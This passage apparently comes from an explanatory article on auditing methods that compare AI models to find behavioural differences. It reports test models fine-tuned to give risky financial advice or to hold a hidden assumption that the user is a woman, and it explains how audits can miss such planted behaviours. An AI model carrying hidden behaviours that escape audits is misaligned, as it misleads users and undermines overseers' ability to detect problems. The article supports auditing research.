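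A language model judge then checked the remaining hypotheses against the same answers, without being told which model each was supposed to describe. Those that passed were tested on 500 new prompts. The team measured each hypothesis's *frequency*, the share of prompts on which the behavior appeared, and its *accuracy*, the share of those prompts on which the behavior was stronger in the predicted model (50% if guessing).

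They kept these measures separate because an earlier score had combined them as

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor would probably care more about the rare but reliable difference.

The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency overall in three comparisons, but the simpler one's descriptions of differences were more general. On a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, much like one of the Delta-Crosscoder's test models, both methods detected the harmful advice. The simpler method's hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. That method also found that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

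In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's. But the hypotheses in this comparison averaged only 63% accuracy for the simpler method and 72% for the SAE method, so some that passed the filters were probably spurious or very weak.

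Both methods missed the planted behavior in a Gemma model that had learned to assume its user was a woman. They instead found real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing the assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. The judge was also inconsistent, treating the phrase "especially for women" in a packing guide as evidence of the assumption in one answer but not in another.

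Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption. Comparing outputs can't reveal a difference that doesn't affect them, however good the filters are.

### How many false alarms an auditor can afford

Jiralerspong and Bricken prefer false alarms to misses because a researcher can test a suspicious latent and discard it, but may not notice a missed one. They describe their crosscoder as a first screening whose results need further testing.

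The cost of those tests depends on how many entries are real. If p is the share of real differences on the list, c is the cost of checking one entry, and M is the cost of missing a real difference, then checking an entry is worthwhile when

p × M > c

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, the team highlighted five latents with clear steering effects, out of 9,262 that were alive and accurately described. If these were the only real differences, checking every latent would be worthwhile only if finding one real difference justified about 1,850 checks. A dangerous hidden behavior could easily justify more than that. The share of latents that reflect real differences may also be higher, because the team didn't study all of them by hand.

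Automating the checks reduces the work involved, but describing and scoring the latents still took about 500,000 queries to Claude for each experiment. Automated filters can also remove the differences an auditor is looking for. Claude flagged latents by their apparent link to a list of known harms, so it could have missed a new kind of problem with a harmless-looking description.

The argument for accepting false alarms also depends on follow-up tests being able to expose them. Steering can rule out a latent that has no effect on behavior, but a latent for hiking trails can steer Llama and still be a false alarm if Qwen has the same concept. To reject it, the auditor has to look for the concept in Qwen without relying on the linear map, for example by testing whether several of Qwen's latents respond to the same texts.
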